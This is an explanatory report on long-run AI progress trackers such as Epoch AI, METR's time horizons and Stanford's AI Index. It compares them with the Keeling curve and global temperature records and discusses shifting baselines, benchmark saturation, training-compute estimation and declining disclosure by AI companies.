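# Long-run AI progress trackers as reference points for public and policy judgments of risk

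## What AI progress trackers are and why people keep them

An AI progress tracker is a data series on progress in artificial intelligence that one group updates over years. Three are well known. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, records how much computing power goes into AI models and how well the models score on tests. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates the length of the tasks that can be finished by AI agents, which are systems that work on a computer with little supervision. Stanford University's AI Index publishes a yearly collection of indicators, from patents to laws. Researchers, investors, journalists and officials consult all three. Some people also hope that a fixed record will prevent normalization, which here means that the public gets used to gradual advances, forgets how far AI has come, and so is no longer concerned.

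A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions for scoring AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* gives the example of ImageNet, in which a program must identify as many as it can of more than 14 million images. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023, but by August 2025 at least 136 newer models outscored it on a composite of benchmarks, according to *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* in the newsletter Obsolete. GPT-6 Astra is a frontier model of 2026. It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI built, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

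Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second perform about 8.6 × 10^24 in 100 days. Doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. If the quantity grows by a factor r over a period t, its doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln r. The computing power behind notable models has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a doubling time of roughly seven months.

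### How steady progress goes unnoticed

Suppose some ability of AI models doubles every four months. Someone who compares each new model with the one from four months earlier will see a twofold improvement every time, and it will soon stop seeming newsworthy. Over three years, the nine doublings multiply to a 512-fold improvement, which that person won't see by making only four-month comparisons.

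When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, *New Scientist* wrote that its modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Obsolete objected that reviewers were comparing GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, while they remembered GPT-4 as a leap over much older technology. It reported that GPT-4 had scored 25 out of 100 on a composite of benchmarks and GPT-5 scored 69. It also said that the *New Scientist* reporter, when asked which tests showed the slowdown, pointed to two old ones. GPT-4 had already scored 86% on one of them, a general-knowledge quiz, which left GPT-5 almost no room to improve.

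For a fairer comparison, Obsolete used METR's series. GPT-3 could handle programming tasks that take a person about nine seconds, GPT-4 tasks of five minutes, and GPT-5 tasks of two hours and seventeen minutes, each with a 50% chance of success. Obsolete took the drop from a 33-fold gain to a 27-fold gain as a sign of a relative slowdown, though it noted that the second gap between releases was five months shorter. The slowdown disappears when the gains are adjusted for time, so Obsolete slightly understated the change even though it was arguing against the short view. The first gain took 34 months, a doubling every 6.7 months, and the second took 29 months, a doubling every 6.1 months.

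In TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (2025), the same writer had earlier described a growing sense that chatbots had hardly improved since GPT-4, just as OpenAI was reporting record scores on some of the hardest technical tests. Part of the problem was that the gains came in mathematics and programming, where most people never look. Neither article measured public opinion, so the evidence that people had normalized AI's progress consists of headlines and impressions from one author.

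The idea of shifting baselines comes from fisheries science. In a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, Pauly (1995) argued that each generation of fisheries scientists measures losses against the stocks that existed when their careers began. By the time the next generation starts, stocks have shrunk further, and the new scientists take these smaller stocks as their baseline. As a result, nobody notices the full decline, and managers base recovery targets on stocks that were already depleted. Pauly wanted the field to incorporate old accounts, such as that of a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s considered bluefin tuna a nuisance because they got tangled in his mackerel nets.

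Obsolete calls the AI version a "boiling frog situation." It does not mention Pauly, but it describes a similar mechanism, in which the point of comparison moves along with the thing compared. Pauly's baselines vanish because people retire, whereas anyone who used GPT-4 in 2023 can still remember it, so a reminder ought to be enough, but one is hard to find. When Obsolete's writer looked for GPT-4's results on the eight main benchmarks of a recent composite, he found only one, and it was for a later version of the model. Developers had moved on to new tests and nobody had gone back to run the old model on them, which is the gap a tracker is meant to fill.

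### The three main trackers

Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* recounts that the group began in 2021 as volunteers collecting data on machine-learning models. After their 2022 paper on training compute succeeded, they founded an organization, which Jaime Sevilla directs. It maintains databases of models, chips, data centers and investment, and tests new models as they appear. It also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates models' capability on a single scale from their scores on dozens of benchmarks. Most of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave about $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch AI's *Funders* lists an amount, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI also does contract work for AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and holds some semiconductor and AI stocks. OpenAI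 commissioned the FrontierMath benchmark, and in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla said it was a mistake to have told only the contributors who asked.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) was founded in 2023 by staff who left another AI safety nonprofit. Beth Barnes, a co-founder who used to work at OpenAI, is chief executive, and Chris Painter is president. It had about 30 people in the spring of 2026, when the *New York Times* ran the profile that The Star reprinted as *How do you measure an AI boom?*. METR is funded by donations, including money from Britain's AI Security Institute and The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and by a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, but it depends on the companies it measures for extensive free access to their models.

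METR's best-known series is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR introduced it in March 2025 with figures for models going back to 2019. Updates are irregular. The log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists fifteen additions of models between March 2025 and May 2026, some a day apart and others two months apart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest large revision on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks of about a working week and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, taking both figures from the technology publication The Information.

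The AI Index is a book-length report that has come out almost every year since 2017. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) hosts it with support from outside partners. Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International and Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California chair its steering committee, whose members include people from Anthropic, Google and Salesforce. The ninth edition, published in April 2026, covers research, technical performance, the economy, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. One of its headline findings is that the best models went from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in a single year. HAI compiles much of this material from other organizations, including LinkedIn, GitHub, McKinsey and Epoch AI.

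Epoch AI supplies data to the AI Index. It also republishes METR's figures, taken directly from METR's own analysis, in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and in 2025 it worked on a software engineering benchmark for METR. When two of these three trackers agree, they may therefore be reporting the same estimate.

### What the keepers say they are for

None of the three groups says its purpose is to counter normalization. In its first year, Epoch described itself as a group that forecast transformative AI and wanted to "enable better governance" of the transition. Its later statements are more reserved. Sevilla says that people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average, and Epoch AI makes no policy recommendations and says it is neutral on whether AI progress is good. The AI Index comes closer to the idea of a reference point because it says it focuses on "the long-term patterns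 underneath the headlines", but its editors offer those patterns as evidence for all kinds of decisions.

METR is the most openly concerned with danger. It thinks humanity could lose control of AI systems, possibly too fast to react once the danger is obvious, and concludes that the world needs "evidence-backed early warnings". Warning people about what is coming is different from reminding them of what has already happened. In *Why donate?*, METR recommends its time-horizon work to donors because it is used in forecasts of when AI will transform society.

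The people who use the charts as reference points are mostly not the people who make them. Obsolete used METR's series to provide the long-run comparison that reviewers of GPT-5 lacked. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR's chart misleads about real work, but grants that for years it was "one of the clearest ways" to convey exponential growth.

This difference in purpose affects how trackers are maintained. A group that wants to know what the newest systems can do will replace an easy test with a harder one and spend its limited staff time on the models that matter most for risk. METR warns against treating its series as a complete record of the most capable models, and in the summer of 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A group that wanted a fixed reference point for later comparison would rather keep running the old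 test and leave no gaps in the record.

### From a record to a judgment of risk

A tracker can work against normalization only if it records a quantity that keeps its meaning over the years, people see it, they read it correctly, and they change their judgment of risk as a result. The following sections discuss these four conditions in order.

Keeping the meaning of a score constant is hard because models become too capable for the tests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how the task set grew from 170 to 228 in January 2026, with 73 tasks added, 15 dropped and 53 others revised. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November revision added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These changes allowed the series to continue,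 but they also raised the question of whether two hours on the new tasks is the same as two hours on the old. The ECI has a similar problem. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it may revisit those values. It also refits the whole index when new data arrive, so an old model's score can shift slightly without a new test.

METR's chart has been seen more widely than most statistics. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told the *New York Times* that it had "escaped containment" from Silicon Valley, and The Star describes Wall Street investors poring over it. But when GPT-5 came out, the chart had been public for five months, and the *New Scientist* reporter still used two benchmarks that had little room left to show improvement.

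People who do look at the trackers often misread them. Sydney Von Arx, who works on METR's technical staff, complained to *MIT Technology Review* that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways, a remark that Thompson quotes. The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to do it, but it is commonly mistaken for the length of time an agent can work alone. Even a specialist group, Epoch AI, introduces METR's figure as the longest task a model can complete, although the model would be expected to fail half the time at tasks of that length. Newsroom America gives the doubling time of METR's original plot as four months, but the original finding was about seven, and the shorter figure fits only the recent models.

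There is little evidence on the last link, and the clearest cases are people who study AI professionally. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours, though with a range from 5.3 to 66, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative. METR's estimates can also lower expectations. The forecaster ryan_greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025, but METR's figures fell well short, and *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate. Both forecasters now work at METR, and both were revising their views about the speed of AI progress.

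People who look at the same curve can still disagree about the danger. When the *New York Times* asked METR's researchers how likely an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors, was to begin in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%.

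## What the carbon dioxide and temperature records teach about keeping a long series

Climate science has two long public records of gradual change, in atmospheric carbon dioxide and in the Earth's surface temperature, both decades older than any AI tracker. Their keepers have repeatedly changed instruments while keeping new readings comparable with those from the 1950s. METR and Epoch AI are trying to do something similar when they change tests.

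### The Keeling curve

In March 1958 Charles David Keeling, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, began measuring carbon dioxide at an observatory on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs the observatory. The first reading was 313 parts per million (ppm), according to Morgan and Keeling's *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* (2025). The average for July 2026 was 429.12 ppm, according to NOAA's *Trends in CO2*. The graph of the readings is called the Keeling curve, and Keeling's son Ralph has been in charge of it since 2005.

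The carbon dioxide record has measured the same quantity throughout. *How we measure background CO2 levels on Mauna Loa* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) defines it as the number of carbon dioxide molecules per million molecules of dry air. A count of molecules per cubic meter would fall whenever the air warmed or rose up the mountain, even with no carbon dioxide added or removed. Including water vapor would also make the figure vary with humidity. Air that contains 413 ppm when dry contains only 400.6 ppm when 3% of its molecules are water, a difference of about ten times the rise between July 2025 and July 2026.

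Instruments drift, so NOAA keeps comparing the air with gas from cylinders whose carbon dioxide content it knows. The analyzer measures a reference gas every hour, and about every two weeks it measures five standard gases that span 350 to 430 ppm. Staff also run "target" cylinders through the system as if their content were unknown. If the reading is wrong, they know the calibration has failed.

The scale is based on 15 primary cylinders. About every year and a half, NOAA's laboratory determines their carbon dioxide content again from pressure, volume and temperature. It uses these cylinders sparingly so that each one builds up a history over decades, and it passes the scale on to thousands of working cylinders through comparisons that take less work. Technicians check a working cylinder again when it is nearly empty. If its carbon dioxide content has drifted, they can recalculate the old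 readings, because NOAA keeps the instruments' raw output.

This system allowed NOAA to replace its infrared analyzer with a laser-based one in 2019 without starting a new series. NOAA also has an outside check because it has measured alongside Scripps since 1974, and Scripps uses its own calibration scale, analyzers and rules for excluding air affected by local plants or traffic. Tans and Thoning put the average difference between the two sets of monthly figures from 1974 to 2019 at 0.07 ppm. AI trackers rarely have a check this good, and Epoch AI's copy of METR's time horizons does not provide one.

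### The eruption of 2022

Mauna Loa erupted on November 28, 2022, and lava crossed the observatory's road and took out its power lines. NOAA installed a substitute system on Maunakea, a neighboring volcano, on December 8. NOAA had started looking into a backup site there months earlier, so it lost little more than a week of data, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Battling nature to keep climate project alive at Mauna Loa*.

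The air on the two mountains differs slightly, so the move created a splice, a join between an old series and a new one. The safest way to make a splice is to run both series at once for a while. Scripps put a nearly identical analyzer on Maunakea, which began measuring on December 14, and processed the data with the same algorithms. Scripps planned to keep that analyzer running for at least a year after measurements resumed on Mauna Loa, according to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Update on CO2 readings commencing at Maunakea*. The Mauna Loa instrument resumed measuring on March 8, 2023, and a year later Scripps had overlapping records it could use to see how the sites differed by season and altitude.

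NOAA also told readers, in a notice copied in *December 2022 NOAA Maunaloa update*, that the figures from December 2022 to July 4, 2023 come from a site about 21 miles north of the Mauna Loa observatory. In the spring of 2024 the observatory still had no road access or mains power. NOAA had used solar panels to restore only about a third of the measurements there, including carbon dioxide.

### Paying for it

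Funding problems have threatened the carbon dioxide record more often than lava has. In 1963, cuts to the US Weather Bureau, which then ran the observatory, nearly ended the measurements. Keeling saved them by appealing to the National Science Foundation. He later wrote that "environmental time-series programs have no particular priority in the funding world" (quoted in Hawaiʻi Public Radio, *Maunaloa research station, vital to global CO2 data, could close*, 2025).

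Morgan and Keeling explain that long series are hard to fund because funders want to be associated with groundbreaking work, and continuing a series means repeating what has been done before. One program manager at the National Science Foundation demanded two discoveries a year from the record in return for further funding. The record's fame has not solved the problem and may have made it worse, since environmental programs usually cover one region or discipline and few sponsors feel responsible for the whole planet.

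The latest threat began in 2025, when the Trump administration proposed to eliminate NOAA's research office. A budget document released that June included no money for climate research, Eos reported, and Mauna Loa would have lost its funding. In January 2026 Congress kept the office but gave it nearly 10% less than its estimated 2025 funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2026 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026).

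The administration tried again for 2027. Scientific American's *Carbon dioxide levels in the atmosphere just hit a ‘depressing’ new record* reported that carbon dioxide reached a record monthly average of about 431 ppm in April 2026. That month, a pause in federal grants forced furloughs at the Colorado laboratory that analyzes NOAA's air samples, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*. The staff returned after the money came through on April 16.

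A House committee has since voted to keep the research office but cut its funding by 2%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). The Senate's draft bill also keeps the office, with funding for most of its programs level or slightly higher, Gerard reports in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (2026). Until the two chambers agree, the government is funded by a stopgap that lasts only to December 11, 2026 (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026).

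Scripps also has private support from Schmidt Sciences and Earth Networks. KVIA reports that if NOAA closed the observatory, Scripps could look for other money to stay on the same peak, or move the instruments and accept a break in the record. Epoch AI has a narrower funding base because almost all its listed donations come from one funder.

### Temperature and the moving normal

NOAA, NASA, Britain's Met Office and others calculate the planet's average temperature from thousands of weather stations on land and from ships and buoys at sea. They first subtract each place's average over a reference period from its readings. The result, called an anomaly, is how much warmer or colder than usual that place was. They can then average anomalies from a cold mountain and a warm valley together. They weight the anomalies by area so that regions with many stations do not dominate.

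The raw temperature readings need adjusting because the way people take them has changed. A weather station may move from a town to an airport, or its observer may start reading the thermometer in the morning instead of the afternoon. Sailors used to haul up seawater in buckets, and it cooled by evaporation before they measured it. Later crews measured it at the engine's water intake, where the reading was slightly too high. Without a correction, the switch from buckets to intakes would look like a warming ocean.

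On land, analysts compare each station's readings with those of its neighbors. If one station's readings suddenly shift and the others' do not, the cause is probably local, and analysts correct for it. At sea, the correction for early measurements taken with buckets raises those temperatures enough that the adjusted global record shows less warming since the nineteenth century than the raw readings do. People who distrust climate science still sometimes cite such adjustments as evidence of manipulation.

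Anyone keeping a long series must also choose what to compare each reading with. Weather services call the average of a 30-year period "normal" and move the period forward every ten years. The current one is 1991–2020. This is a form of rebasing, which means restarting or rescaling a series on a new reference value. A recent baseline is useful to a farmer who wants to know what to expect next summer, but it hides past warming.

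The European Union's Copernicus climate service found that 2024, for example, was 0.72 °C warmer than the 1991–2020 average, which is the current normal. If the 2001–2030 average turns out to be 0.25 °C higher, 2024 will be only 0.47 °C above the new normal, even though no reading will have changed, and a year that is now 0.1 °C above normal will count as cool. Copernicus also found that 2024 was 1.60 °C warmer than the fixed period 1850–1900, and the new normal will not affect that figure. For this reason, the World Meteorological Organization keeps 1961–1990 as a fixed reference for long-term change alongside the moving normal. Reviewers who compare a new AI model only with its latest rivals have a moving reference but no fixed one.

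### How fast people's own baselines move

People seem to update their sense of normal weather much faster than every ten years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) estimated the speed from 2.18 billion Twitter posts written by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a word list to identify posts about the weather and counted them by county and week, reasoning that people comment on weather when they find it unusual.

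They then compared counties with different temperature histories. For each county and week of the year, they calculated how much temperatures in the previous 15 years differed from the 1981–1990 average. Some counties had warmed a lot at a given time of year, while others had hardly changed or had cooled, so the researchers could test whether the same temperature drew fewer comments where people had recently experienced it more often. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties.

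Unusual cold in an already cold season prompted people to comment on the weather, but it no longer did after more than five years in a row. People judged what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most. Unusual heat in hot, humid places lost its novelty even faster, though that estimate is less precise. The effect of heat was smaller and much more uncertain when the analysis included dry places.

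Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped remarking on the weather because they had adapted, for example by buying air conditioners, and it no longer bothered them. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention weather and found that extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure.

The estimate has a striking consequence, which a little algebra makes clear. Call the temperature in year y T(y). The remembered normal is a weighted average of past temperatures:

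B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8), where the weights add up to 1.

If the temperature rises by the same amount each year, the gap between this year and the remembered normal is that amount multiplied by the average age of the remembered weather. With warming of 0.03 °C a year and an average age of four years, the gap is 0.12 °C, and it is still 0.12 °C after a century, when total warming has reached 3 °C. Moore and colleagues found a similar result in 40 climate simulations with high emissions. US temperatures through the twenty-first century were only slightly above zero relative to the remembered normal, and an average of 26% of years felt cooler than expected.

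Climate Central (2019), a nonprofit, applied the idea to one winter and calculated that people in 159 of 239 US locations would have perceived more cold weeks than there were. It based this on temperatures and did not survey residents. The Twitter study has a similar limit, because silence about the weather is only indirect evidence of what people consider normal. It also covers less than three years and infers the length of memory from differences between places rather than from following the same people over time.

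All these people could have looked up the temperature records, and by then the Keeling curve had been running for more than half a century. The existence of public records was evidently not enough to keep their baselines from shifting. But Moore and colleagues did not ask who had looked at the records, so seeing them might still help people keep a stable baseline.

### Did the records change anyone's mind?

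There is surprisingly little evidence on how this famous graph affects climate opinion. Most studies of climate opinion test the influence of weather, politics or news, and treat the record itself as background.

Moore and colleagues cite many studies in which people were more likely to believe in global warming when their local temperature was unusually high, apparently because they substituted their own experience for the global data. But even a disaster may not shift opinion for long. *Perceptions of Climate Change, Sea Level Rise, and Possible Consequences* compared New Jersey surveys from 2012 and 2014. The researchers expected more concern in 2014 because superstorm Sandy had devastated the state, but some ratings were higher in 2012 and others in 2014.

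Politics and trust in scientists seem to influence views of climate change more than the records do. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* describes a 2014 study of whether people blamed a warm winter on climate change. Their politics, their existing beliefs and whether they thought scientists agreed all influenced their answers more than the actual temperature did. In a 2018 survey cited in *Exploring climate change on Twitter using seven aspects*, 83% of US Democrats and 27% of Republicans called climate change a major threat, though both groups had access to the same records.

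The strongest argument for the records is that other people use them to inform the public and make policy. *Talking about Climate Change and Global Warming* found that public awareness of the term "climate change" grew at about the time of a documentary, a scientific report and a Nobel Prize. The documentary was presumably Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth*, which featured the Keeling curve, and scientific assessments rely on the same measurements. Morgan and Keeling say that observing networks are the factual basis for all efforts to limit climate change, and that negotiators need them for treaties. Their claim is plausible, but they run such a network, and the effect they describe is more on experts and officials than on the public.

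Politicians did not rely much on the carbon dioxide curve, even when they argued over NOAA's budget. Inside Climate News reports that at the April 2026 hearing, the Republican chair of the House science committee objected to cuts because they could weaken flash-flood warnings. Several Democrats also argued that the cuts would lead to deaths.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A part per million means the same thing in every laboratory, and a new laboratory can reproduce the scale by weighing gases. AI capability has no such unit. METR's time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it, and the ECI's scale depends on values that Epoch AI chose. Training compute does have a physical unit, but it measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do.

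An old model can still do part of the job of a reference cylinder. If an unaltered model scores differently on a new version of a test, the difference must come from the test. This works only while somebody can run the model, and companies often withdraw old ones. Anyone with an analyzer can measure air, whereas METR needs the cooperation of the companies whose models it measures. Measuring the atmosphere also does not change it, but developers can train their models to do well on a popular benchmark.

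The Keeling curve had another great advantage, which is that scientists knew what it meant. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius showed in 1896, six decades before the measurements began, that carbon dioxide affects the Earth's temperature, as Viste recounts in *Counting his years in CO2* (2026). Air bubbles in ice cores show that the natural level before the Industrial Revolution was 280 ppm or less, which gives scientists a baseline for comparison. The causes of the rise are understood well enough for the Met Office to publish forecasts a year ahead. Its *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2027* attributes part of the expected near-record increase to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. Nobody has a comparable theory of how much danger comes with a doubling of the time horizon. A longer horizon could mean more useful software, more capable cyberattacks or both, depending on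 who uses the model and how well its safeguards work.

AI also changes much faster than temperature, which affects how far the Twitter findings apply. Temperature rises so slowly that someone who remembers the weather of a few years ago will hardly notice the change. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about a hundredfold in two years. Anyone who clearly remembered the AI of two years ago would be astonished by today's. If people are nonetheless getting used to AI progress, they must be comparing over a much shorter period than they do with weather, or they never clearly understood what the older models could do.

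## Choosing between physical inputs and test scores

A tracker can avoid the problem of outgrown tests by counting what goes into AI, such as arithmetic operations, chips or megawatts of electricity. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so they level off as the best models approach that limit, even if the models keep improving. Because a count of operations has no maximum, it flattens only when developers stop using more of them. Operations are also comparable across decades. Each one is a single addition or multiplication, so a program from the 1950s and a model from 2026 can be plotted on the same axis.

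Still, an operation is a less constant unit than a part per million of carbon dioxide. Before 2019, developers typically trained models with 32-bit numbers. Major AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and take fewer resources to process. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its model database, does not adjust for precision, so some of the recorded growth comes from less precise operations.

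### Estimating training compute

Some developers publish their training compute. When they don't, Epoch AI prefers to calculate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

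training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters and 10 trillion (10^13) training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Training on the same data twice doubles the total. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

The formula works well when its inputs are known. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's paper gives the same figure, according to the model's entry in *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of large training runs.

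The second method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilization, the share of peak speed they reach in practice. Utilization is typically 30–50% in large training runs, because chips have to wait for data from memory and from one another. OpenAI disclosed that training its image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. The V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization, which gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

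The same method can check the 6 × 10^24 example. Ten thousand chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilization, would finish in about 17 days. Someone who knew everything except the utilization could only place the total between 4.4 × 10^24 and 7.3 × 10^24.

When a company discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores and compute of models whose compute is known, then finds how much compute usually goes with the undisclosed model's scores. These estimates lack the main advantage of an input series, independence from tests. Epoch AI tells researchers to exclude them from any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, since the reasoning would be circular.

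Each entry in the database has a confidence label that corresponds to a 90% range. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" a factor of 10, and "speculative" a factor of 31. GPT-4's estimate is speculative because it rests on secondhand reports. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 31 is about two years of growth, so the database can't reliably show which of two secretive companies is ahead. It is much more reliable for the long-run trend, because compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, and even large errors hardly affect a slope that steep unless most of them are in the same direction.

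### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, and the gap widens as growth compounds. Over six years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 4,000 and sixfold growth by about 47,000. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

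Epoch AI measures AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Using sales data up to late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The AI Index also reports 3.3-fold growth, but this is probably not independent confirmation, since Epoch AI supplies data to the Index. The estimate covers all the world's AI chips together, and the compute that goes into the largest single models has grown faster.

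In October 2026 Epoch AI published a lower rate, reporting that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for H100s. Epoch AI had also fitted the 3.3-fold trend to quarterly sales, so most of the difference probably comes from leaving out the 2023 surge. An older series, limited to Nvidia and starting in 2019, grew 2.3-fold a year. All three rates can be correct. The main slowdown came at the end of 2023, though a reader who saw only the headlines might think that growth had slowed sharply during 2026. Signs of a further slowdown since 2023 aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

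Power estimates build on the same sales data. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips of each type by their maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other equipment. It estimated that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. This figure assumes that every chip runs at full power at the same time, so it does not measure actual consumption. Epoch AI gives no error range. The 2.5 multiplier comes from a data center with one particular type of server, and a multiplier of 2 would cut the total to 24 gigawatts. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, gives 29.6 gigawatts and the same comparison with New York.

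The power needed for the largest training runs has grown 2.2-fold a year, far more slowly than the number of operations. Longer runs and more efficient chips add operations without requiring more power. Efficiency also affects which data center counts as the biggest. In early November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had the most computing capacity, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. But Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked it second, at about 946 megawatts, behind the 1,037-megawatt site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle.

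### Companies stop disclosing

The formula and the hardware method both need information that companies often don't disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the least disclosed topics, and xAI, which carried out the largest known training run, scored 14.

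Some of that fall comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote the list of 100 indicators for 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they made several harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, and two of these, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place. Stanford HAI tells readers to keep the new criteria in mind, but Lynch's summary of the AI Index gives the drop from 58 to 40 without mentioning them.

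Six companies that were in both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the index scored lower in 2025, with drops ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. The addition of new companies can't explain these drops, though stricter criteria might. The clearest evidence of reduced disclosure comes from the Israeli company AI21 Labs and doesn't depend on the scoring. In 2024 it published its training compute (6 × 10^23 FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it published none of these, yet it was still one of the three most transparent companies in the index.

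This problem affects chip series less because they rely mainly on chipmakers' financial reports and analysts' estimates. But Epoch AI's figures start in 2022 for Nvidia and only in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and it cautions against taking the ranges for Huawei too literally.

### Computation moves elsewhere

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, in a stage called pretraining. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Developers then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models learn to do so largely through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

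GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why with rough numbers. Suppose a model takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With new post-training techniques, the same $2 million could bring a model with only $20 million of pretraining to the same overall performance. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the techniques to a larger model because that would have required more experiments and training data than it had time to produce while rivals were catching up.

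Each generation of GPT before GPT-5 used about 100 times the training compute of the previous one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern. Epoch AI could only estimate GPT-5's compute indirectly because OpenAI did not publish the numbers, but a shortfall would fit what other companies did. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold growth each year would have brought them to 56 times GPT-4's compute by the end of that period.

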